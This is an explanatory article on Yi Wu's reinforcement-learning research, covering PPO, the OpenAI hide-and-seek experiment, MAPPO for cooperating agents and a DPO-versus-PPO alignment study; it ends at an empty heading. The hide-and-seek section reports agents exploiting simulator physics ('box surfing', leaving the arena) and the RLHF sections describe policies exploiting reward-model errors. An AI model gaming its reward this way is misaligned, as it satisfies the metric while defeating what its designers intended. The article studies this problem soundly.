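# Wu Yi's research on reinforcement learning and language model alignment

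## Who Wu Yi is and the learning method his work relies on

Wu Yi, who publishes as Yi Wu, is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Four pieces of his work stand out: an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek (2019), a study of cooperating agents (2021), a comparison of two ways to align language models with human preferences (2024), and AReaL, a system for training language models by RL (2025 onwards). All four involve an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

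Wu received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, according to *Yi Wu 0013*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The speaker's biography for Wu (2025), a December talk titled *Effectively Scaling Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, lists him as a researcher at OpenAI from 2019 to 2020 and mentions a best paper award at the 2016 NIPS conference. He is now an assistant professor at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and heads the OpenPsi Lab, according to Tsinghua University's *OpenPsi Lab* page. In an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, published in English as KrASIA's *What will define AI?*, Wu said that he joined Tsinghua's faculty in October 2018, before his time at OpenAI. Presumably he accepted the post then and took it up after OpenAI. His team founded a company, OpenPsi Inc., in 2023, according to Innovators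 Under 35's *Yi Wu* (2025), an admiring award profile. It seems to be the firm called Prosocial Intelligence in the interview.

His affiliations change from paper to paper. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) lists him under Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists both and adds OpenPsi Inc. The first version of *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists IIIS and Ant Research, part of the Chinese technology company Ant Group, while the fourth, from November 2025, lists only IIIS. The bylines don't show what post, if any, he held at Qi Zhi.

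Wu is the last author on all three papers, the position machine learning researchers usually give to the senior person, and he is also a corresponding author on the alignment comparison. Students and colleagues led the work. Chao Yu and Akash Velu share first authorship of the 2021 study. Shusheng Xu is first author of the 2024 study, and Wei Fu is its second author and the first author of AReaL. "Wu's research" is therefore shorthand for the work of a fairly stable group.

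In the 36Kr interview, from late 2025, Wu also gave his view of how people and AI systems should work together. He expects people's instructions to become simpler and vaguer, while systems get better at working out what a person wants and doing it unprompted. In his example, a home robot hears its owner mention a lost power bank and searches for it based on the owner's habits and its memory of where the power bank last was. He argued that RL suits this because nobody can give a machine instructions for ten hours straight, and because learning through interaction can teach a system to ask when it is uncertain. The point about asking bears most directly on alignment, since a question gives the person a chance to correct a wrong guess. But he made it in passing, and RL does not guarantee that a system will learn to ask. If every question reduces the system's reward, training will teach it to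 stop asking. The lab's undated page describes a similar aim of building more interactive AI that collaborates better with humans.

### Learning from reward

A simulated footballer is a few metres from the goal. The *state* is everything relevant about the moment, such as the positions of the ball and the players. The *actions* are to pass, dribble or shoot. A *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Here the policy is a neural network, which might give passing 0.55, dribbling 0.35 and shooting 0.10 in this state. The program picks an action at random with those probabilities, the simulator works out the next state, and the cycle repeats until the attack ends. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. The *reward* is a number the simulator returns, say 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else.

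The aim is to find network weights, written $\theta$, that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the rollouts the policy would produce. The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count less than earlier ones, and when it equals 1, all rewards count equally.

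In RL, unlike in learning by example, nobody tells the footballer which action was correct. The training program can only run many rollouts, check which ones earned reward, and adjust the weights to make the actions in those rollouts more probable. This works badly if done crudely, because three poor passes and one lucky shot would all get the same credit for a goal.

A second network, the *value function* or *critic*, makes the credit more precise. It takes a state and predicts how much reward will follow under the current policy. Suppose it predicts 0.3 for the footballer's position, meaning that about three attacks in ten from here end in a goal. The footballer shoots and scores. The outcome exceeds the prediction by 0.7, which is the *advantage* of the shot. If the shot had missed, the advantage would have been −0.3. Training then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage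 and lowers it for those with negative advantage, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. Over many attempts, shooting from that spot becomes more probable only if it leads to a goal more than three times in ten.

In longer rollouts, the program has to estimate the advantage of each step because later actions and luck also affect the outcome. Yu and colleagues use a common method, Generalized Advantage Estimation, which combines the critic's short-range predictions with the rewards received. They also point out that the critic is used only during training, to reduce noise in the updates. The policy alone picks the actions, so the critic can use information that the policy doesn't have, and the work on cooperating agents relies heavily on this.

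### Whose data the policy learns from

Rollouts take a lot of computation to produce, so it helps to reuse them, but whether that is safe depends on which policy produced them. *On-policy* learning uses data from the current policy and then discards it. *Off-policy* learning also uses data from older or entirely different policies, usually stored in a replay buffer. Off-policy methods learn more from each rollout, but the old data shows what happens when the old policy plays. If the footballer used to shoot wildly and has since learned to pass, a buffer full of wild shots covers situations that now rarely come up and contains little information about the ones that do.

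PPO counts as an on-policy method, though Yu and colleagues note in a footnote that it corrects for slightly old data but keeps no buffer of samples from the whole of training. PPO needs this correction because the program collects a large batch of rollouts, splits it into smaller portions, and updates the weights after each one. From the second portion onwards, the policy being trained differs slightly from the policy that generated the data.

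### How PPO limits each update

PPO handles the gap by comparing the two policies action by action. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the batch and $\pi_\theta$ the one now in training. For each action in the data, the program computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$u_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means that the action has become twice as likely. Fu and colleagues state the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, in this form:

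$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \min\Big(u_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}\big(u_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)\right]$$

$\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The objective multiplies the advantage by both the original ratio and the clipped ratio, then takes the smaller product.

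The shot that scored had an advantage of +0.7. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, the upper limit on the ratio is 1.2. The old policy gave shooting a probability of 0.10, and after a few portions of the batch the new policy gives it 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. The plain product is 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the objective uses the smaller value, 0.84. It would still be 0.84 if the probability rose to 0.14 or 0.20. Once the probability passes 0.12, the objective's slope is zero and this shot no longer contributes to the update.

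Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose the shot had missed, with an advantage of −0.3, but its probability had risen to 0.13 because updates from other samples changed the shared weights. The plain product is −0.39 and the clipped one is −0.36. The minimum is the unclipped −0.39, so the slope is not zero and training can still bring the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes only the incentive to go further in a direction that already looked good.

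The probability can still go past the limit. Nothing in the formula pulls a probability of 0.13 back to 0.12, and other samples can push it higher. The limit also resets with the next batch, when the current policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If every batch raised the probability of the shot exactly to its limit, it would grow by a fifth each time and go from 0.10 to about 0.89 in twelve batches. PPO thus permits large changes, but requires the policy to collect new samples along the way. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan et al., 2026), the report on the second version of AReaL, still called PPO "foundational".

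### A language model as a policy

None of this requires a football pitch. A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. That already makes it a policy. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token on the end. A rollout is one full answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

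$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model produces it 36% of the time.

The environment is trivial compared with a game, because adding a token to a text needs no simulator. The reward is the difficult part. Fu and colleagues train models to solve mathematics and programming problems, and give a reward only at the last token, based on whether the answer is right. That single reward applies to the whole answer, which can run to 32,000 tokens.

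This setting also explains why Wu said in the 36Kr interview that he now ranks prompts first among three ingredients of good RL, ahead of the reward model and the search for solutions. He compared training to tutoring, where a pupil gives up on problems that are too hard and learns nothing from those that are too easy. The way advantages are calculated has the same effect, because only problems that the model sometimes solves change its weights much. If every attempt at a problem fails, the critic learns to predict failure, the outcome matches the prediction, and the advantage is about zero. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

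### From imitation to human feedback

A language model's first training, on large amounts of text, teaches it to continue documents rather than answer questions. The usual next step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). People collect good example answers, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token in them, given the tokens before it. Because the model learns by imitation, SFT needs no reward and no rollouts, but the model sees only what the examples contain and gets no feedback on its own answers.

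*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) supplies that verdict. In the form that Xu and colleagues describe, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns from these pairs to score each answer, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. In the RL stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the language model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers.

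The score alone would be a dangerous target. The reward model has seen a limited set of comparisons, and outside that set its scores can be badly wrong. RL is good at finding such errors, and Xu and colleagues mention erroneous and needlessly complex answers among the known results. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the SFT model from which training began:

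$$J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the tuned model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the tuned model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer, the two logarithms differ by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The penalty is then 0.23, and the answer has to score at least that much better to offset it. The average difference between the logarithms over the tuned model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

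The penalty and PPO's clipping both compare the current model with an older one. Clipping uses the version that generated the latest batch, which changes every time, while the penalty in basic RLHF uses a fixed reference, the SFT model. A model could therefore stay within the clipping limit at every step and still, after a few hundred batches, write text that the SFT model would almost never produce. The penalty discourages this because it depends on the total distance from the SFT model.

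## 2017 to 2022: agents that compete and cooperate

Wu worked on groups of learning agents before he turned to language models. Unlike the lone footballer, an agent in a group shares its environment with other agents that are also learning, so an action that worked a thousand games ago may fail now even though the rules haven't changed.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed a remedy called MADDPG. Wu, then at Berkeley, and Ryan Lowe contributed equally. In MADDPG, each agent has its own critic, which receives all agents' observations and actions during training, while the agent's policy uses only its own observations. Because the critic receives every agent's actions, changes in the other agents' policies no longer look like changes in the environment. The method is off-policy and learns from a buffer of up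 to a million past samples. In one test, a "speaker" knows which of three landmarks is the target and has to direct a "listener" to it. MADDPG pairs succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, and 20.6% for TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. The TRPO agents were trained without MADDPG's kind of critic, so their result is little evidence of how well PPO could perform with one.

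### Hide-and-seek

At OpenAI, Wu joined a much larger experiment, in which agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an area with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each agent saw what was in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone, and 30 range sensors measured its distance to things in every direction.

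A game lasts 240 steps. During the preparation phase, which is the first 40%, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. After that, each hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far from the play area gets −10. Agents get no reward for using boxes or ramps. They learn by self-play with PPO. Hiders and seekers use the same policy network, so each side always faces an opponent of about its own strength. As in MADDPG, the critic has access to the full state of the game.

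At first the hiders run and the seekers chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders start building forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learn to stop this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and locking them there.

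The researchers expected the progression to end here. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began "box surfing". They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock the spare boxes too before building. Their reward kept falling despite this last defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

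In the simulator, the move action applied a force to the agent even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could take the box along. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way, because their feet push back as hard as their hands pull. RL reinforces actions that earn reward, whether they rely on an intended feature of the simulator or an accidental one. The same weakness makes a reward model a dangerous target for training a language model. Baker and colleagues saw other exploits, such as hiders that left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

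Fixing the physics would not remove all such surprises. In one variant, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The rules allowed this, and it did not depend on a bug.

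### What the progression needed, and what carried over

The method needed large batches. With the standard batch of 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, training took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, the fourth stage (the 110 million implied above is a rounder count). Batches half that size needed only slightly more games, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. The all-seeing critic was also essential. When Baker and colleagues hid from the critic whatever the agent itself couldn't see, training on the same computing budget never got past ramp use. Varied layouts helped too. With one agent per team, no walls and fixed starting positions, only two stages appeared.

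To test whether the agents had learned anything useful beyond hide-and-seek, the team retrained them on five new tasks. It compared them with untrained networks and with agents previously rewarded for reaching rarely visited states, a form of "intrinsic motivation". The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the intrinsically motivated agents at counting objects that had moved out of view. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they eventually did as well as the networks that started untrained, but learned more slowly.

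The shelter result is the most awkward, since these agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues call the overall differences "not drastic" and suspect that the agents' skills are too entangled to reuse. A further test supports this, as agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. The experiment is good evidence that competition can produce complicated behaviour from a simple reward, but weak evidence that the resulting skills are general.

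Wu was one of several main contributors. According to the note on the paper's first page, he created the navigation tasks in the test suite and the comparisons with intrinsic motivation, and contributed to the variants of the environment. Others conceived the project and obtained the first results. His comparisons found that agents rewarded for novelty moved boxes a lot when the reward was based only on box positions, but far less when it was based on a fuller description of the scene. Rewarding novelty therefore required someone to decide in advance which kinds were interesting, a decision that self-play did not require.

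### MAPPO: ordinary PPO for a team

OpenAI ran hide-and-seek on a large distributed training system. Academic groups had far less computing power and mostly used off-policy methods for multi-agent problems. Yu and colleagues suspected that these groups chose them partly because PPO had a reputation for using data inefficiently. They tested whether it did, using a desktop machine with one graphics card.

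Their approach uses *centralized training with decentralized execution*, as MADDPG and hide-and-seek did. Training may use information from every agent, but each agent acts only on its own observations. In MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), the policy receives the local observation, the critic also receives global information, and all agents share one reward. IPPO (independent PPO) differs only in that its critic receives just the local observation, so any performance gap between the two measures the effect of the critic's extra information.

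Yu and colleagues propose no new algorithm but identify five settings that determine whether PPO works in a team, and give advice on each.

The authors advise two settings for the critic. The first is to rescale its targets with a running mean and standard deviation, because the rewards it has to predict change in size as the agents improve. In one task, total reward ranges from below −200 to 0. Rescaling never hurt performance and often helped a lot. The second is to give the critic both global information and details specific to the agent, without duplicates. Joining all the agents' observations together worked badly on maps with many agents because the input became too long. The summary supplied by the StarCraft environment was shorter but left out details such as which actions an agent could take.

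Two more settings limit how far the policy moves on one batch of data. PPO normally passes over each batch several times. For teams, the authors recommend at most 10 passes on hard tasks and 15 on easy ones, without splitting the batch into portions. An undivided batch gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. They also recommend a clipping limit $\epsilon$ below 0.2. If a footballer shoots with probability 0.10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, clipping removes the incentive to raise that probability above 0.105 on the current batch. They hypothesize that smaller changes keep training stable because every change in one agent's policy disturbs what the others have learned.

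The fifth setting is batch size. As in hide-and-seek, final performance was poor below a critical size. Above it, larger batches brought little gain and could waste data. The group again found large batches important when it later applied PPO to language models.

### Results on four tests

The four tests were battles from the video game StarCraft II, football drills, the card game Hanabi, and small particle worlds that included the speaker-and-listener task. The main comparison was with QMIX, an off-policy method that learns a score for each agent's actions and combines these into a score for the team. CDS and SAD, also off-policy, had done well in football and Hanabi respectively. In the particle worlds, MAPPO performed about as well as QMIX and beat MADDPG on the speaker-and-listener task. Selected results from the other tests are below.

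| Test | MAPPO | IPPO | Off-policy methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 6h_vs_8z, % won | 88.3 | 84.4 | QMIX 9.4 |
| StarCraft 27m_vs_30m, % won | 93.8 | 69.5 | QMIX 39.1 |
| StarCraft 3s5z_vs_3s6z, % won | 84.4 | 82.8 | QMIX 82.8 |
| Football, hard counterattack, % scored | 77.4 | same method | QMIX 3.2, CDS 58.4 |
| Hanabi, two players, points out of 25 | 23.89 | 24.00 | SAD 23.87 |
| Hanabi, five players, points out of 25 | 23.04 | 20.75 | SAD 22.06 |

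These numbers support the claim that PPO is a strong baseline, but the largest gaps overstate its advantage. QMIX did worst on the map 6h_vs_8z, where six units fight eight, and came much closer to PPO on most StarCraft maps. QMIX also failed at every football drill, so CDS is the more informative comparison there. The claim about data efficiency also needs qualifying. With the same number of samples, MAPPO was comparable to or better than RODE, a newer off-policy method, on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, but on the map MMM2 it won 51.6% of battles while RODE won 89.8%. MAPPO reached 90.6% there only with more training.

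The shared critic explains little of the StarCraft success, since IPPO does nearly as well as MAPPO on almost every map, with 27m_vs_30m an exception. IPPO's results on 6h_vs_8z varied widely between training runs, but so did those of one of the two versions of MAPPO. The football results can't show whether the critic helps, because each player already observes the full state, which makes the two methods identical. Hanabi provides the best evidence that it does. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and MAPPO's critic sees those as well. This made no difference with two players but raised the score by more than two points with five. Together with the hide-and-seek result, this suggests that the critic's extra information helps when agents are missing something important.

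### How predictable the StarCraft battles were

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic problem with the StarCraft tests. Every battle on a given map begins with the same units in the same places. They trained a version of MAPPO whose agents saw only their own ID number and how many steps had passed, so the agents couldn't react to the battle and could only repeat a learned sequence of moves. On several maps these agents did as well as agents with normal vision, and on others, including 27m_vs_30m, they still won often.

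However, they learned no good policy on four maps, including 6h_vs_8z, where MAPPO had its most striking win over QMIX. Memorized moves therefore don't explain that win. The criticism is more serious for the many scores near 100% on the easier maps.

SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, randomizes the units and their starting positions, and the blind agents fail on all its maps. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, finishing far ahead on two maps and performing similarly on most others, with less data. Ellis and colleagues point out that QMIX needs more memory and that MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped at 10 million steps, so longer training might have changed the ranking. MAPPO and IPPO were again almost identical.

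### When agents share one policy

Yu and colleagues had all agents on a team use the same networks, a practice called *parameter sharing*, which mattered far more on StarCraft than the critic did. When they gave each agent its own networks, the win rate fell from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z and from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2, probably because a shared network learns from every agent's experience, while separate networks each get a fraction of the data.

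But sharing has a cost, which Wu's own group examined a year later. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a tiny game. Two agents each choose action 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both use the same policy, which picks 0 with probability $\alpha$. Their expected reward is

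$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If both agents share a policy, the team gets at most half of the maximum reward on average, which it achieves when each agent flips a fair coin. Two separate policies solve the game easily because one agent can always pick 0 and the other can always pick 1.

Fu and colleagues also prove that QMIX and similar methods can't represent this game's payoffs. Those methods require the team's best joint action to consist of each agent's individual best action. If the first agent scores 0 above 1, the equally good solution in which it picks 1 can't count as best. If both agents score their two actions equally, all four combinations tie, including the two that earn nothing. They conclude that such methods "fundamentally fail to converge", which goes further than the proof, because a method could undervalue one solution and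 still converge on the other, which earns the full reward. Their experiments support the conclusion better. In a game where two agents have to cross a narrow bridge from opposite ends, QMIX averaged −1.18 and a fully shared policy −0.64, against a best possible score of −0.48.

A simple fix is to give the shared network the agent's ID number as well, so that it can behave differently for each agent while still learning from everyone's data. This version scored −0.48 on the bridge. On the StarCraft map 5m_vs_6m, it won 89.1% of battles, against 35.3% without the ID and 44.4% with separate networks. But on 6h_vs_8z, even the policy without IDs won 79.9%, so the toy game overstates the problem when agents' observations already tell them apart. Wu and his coauthors advise always including agent-specific information and trying separate networks only when there are few agents. Separate networks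 helped in some football drills.

The football results seem unreliable. In the pass-and-shoot drill, the shared policy with IDs won 43.4% of the time, while Yu and colleagues report 94.9% for MAPPO. Differences in training length or tuning may explain the gap, but such a large gap between two papers from the same group is a reason not to rely on any single football result.

Fu and colleagues also tried letting the agents choose in turn, with each one seeing the earlier choices. The probability of the joint action is then a product of conditional probabilities, as it is for the tokens in a language model's answer. In a four-player version of the game, 24 of the 256 combinations earn reward. The turn-taking policy learned all 24, while independent policies settled on one. In StarCraft, two marines that chose this way learned to stand still and fire alternately, so that the enemy kept turning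 from one to the other and reached neither. Training is slower this way, and each agent has to receive the choices the others have just made.

### MAPPO as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use MAPPO as a standard point of comparison, and some recent results suggest that the central critic helps more than it did in StarCraft. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources across a network of centres, MAPPO averaged −5.68 over the last 100 training episodes and IPPO averaged −17.81. *Quantum Frog* (2026) uses a small game in which two frogs cross traffic together. With one car on the road, both frogs got across 75.0% of the time under MAPPO and 43.0% under independent Q-learning. With six cars, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. These two methods differ in their learning algorithm as well as in the information they use during training, so the critic may explain only part of the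 gap.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) raised further doubts about the tests. The study trained MAPPO and IPPO agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios. Remembering what they have seen should help agents in cooperative games with hidden information, but memory significantly improved results in only 16 scenarios (43%). It helped on all 12 StarCraft-style maps, old and new. One agent's private information helped predict what a teammate would do on two thirds of the older maps and the same share of the SMACv2-style ones, so the redesign may have added less need for coordination than its creators intended. However, the agents did not use parameter sharing, the feature that had made the biggest difference to MAPPO on StarCraft.

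## 2024: is DPO better than PPO for aligning language models?

In early 2024, industry and academia seemed to favour different ways of aligning language models. The leading chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, used RLHF with PPO, while the top results on academic benchmarks often came from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a reward model or rollouts. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert attributes DPO's popularity to its accessibility. DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF openly, and that autumn open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed that it worked.

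Xu and colleagues asked whether DPO was better than PPO or only seemed so because academics were getting poor results from PPO. Their study, presented at the ICML conference in 2024, argues that DPO has a flaw in principle and, with stronger evidence, that PPO performs better with the right settings.

### From a reward model to DPO

Both methods start from the same data: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. RLHF first fits a reward model by making this loss as small as possible:

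$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into the predicted probability that people choose $y_w$. The loss is 0.31 if $y_w$ scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

DPO removes the reward model in three steps. Step one uses a known solution of the RLHF objective. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

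$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer.

Step two solves the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

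Step three puts this expression into the reward model's loss. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

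At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The loss depends only on the two answers in the pair, so it doesn't specify how the remaining probability should be distributed among other answers.

### Can DPO go wrong where PPO can't?

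PPO can exploit errors in a reward model. Xu and colleagues argue that DPO shares this weakness and has another that PPO lacks. Assuming perfect optimization, they prove that the policies PPO can produce from a best-fitting reward model are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss, so DPO can produce some policies that PPO cannot.

Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ a probability of 0. The data consist of one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is minimized whenever $b$ is 0. DPO may therefore give $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$, which is absent from the data, a probability of 0.9. PPO can't produce this policy because the penalty for giving $y_3$ any probability is infinite.

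The example depends on that zero, but a real reference model never rules out an answer completely, because a language model gives every token some probability. The paper doesn't work through a case without the zero, but we can work it out from its formulas. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, $\beta$ is 1, and 80% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The DPO loss is smallest whenever $y_1$ is four times as likely as $y_2$, so one solution is 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. Suppose also that a reward model scores the three answers 0, −1.39 and 3.11. The gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ predicts the 80% exactly, and no data contradict the score of $y_3$. The best policy for this reward model is also 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90.

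For any policy $\pi$ that minimizes the DPO loss, the reward $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ fits the data as well as any reward can, and $\pi$ is the optimal policy for that reward. So if the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, PPO and DPO have the same set of solutions.

This is a deduction from the paper's equations, not a published correction, but later proofs support it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the optimum. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) contains a similar theorem for restricted sets of policies.

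Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, they argue that the equivalence fails when the reference model strongly favours the worse answer, because DPO then only improves on the reference and may still leave the worse answer more likely. Suppose the reference model makes the worse answer 100 times as likely, the true reward gap is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal RLHF policy improves the odds of the better answer by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, so the worse answer is still over 13 times as likely. This is a danger for anyone who starts from a poor reference model. But with enough comparisons to reveal the true reward gap, DPO has the same target odds, so the example doesn't show a difference between the two methods.

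Any gap in practice must then come from factors the theorem leaves out. PPO trains on fresh samples, and a reward model fitted to limited data may score unseen answers more accurately than a DPO policy does. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data. The reward model also scored some missing answers too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues credit this to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

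### Safety and dialogue

The group then tested both methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 pairs of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They labeled the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They measured the results with the dataset's official scoring models, which they did not use in training. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

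| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

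DPO improved by 16 points when the starting model had first learned to write answers like those in the dataset. PPO hardly needed this step. The authors attribute the difference to *distribution shift*: DPO learns from answers that its model would rarely write, so it learns little about the answers the model does write.

Iterated DPO addresses the problem directly by training on new answers from the model itself. A reward model labels which answers are better, DPO trains on these pairs, and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round. Safety reached 99.7% after two rounds, but helpfulness stayed far below PPO's. Iterated DPO also loses part of DPO's appeal because it again requires a reward model and sampling.

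PPO had a modest lead on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. It preferred PPO to iterated DPO by 36 to 28, a difference that could easily be chance. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29% over DPO and 38% to 33% over iterated DPO. They agreed with GPT-4 only about 60% of the time.

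### Three settings for PPO

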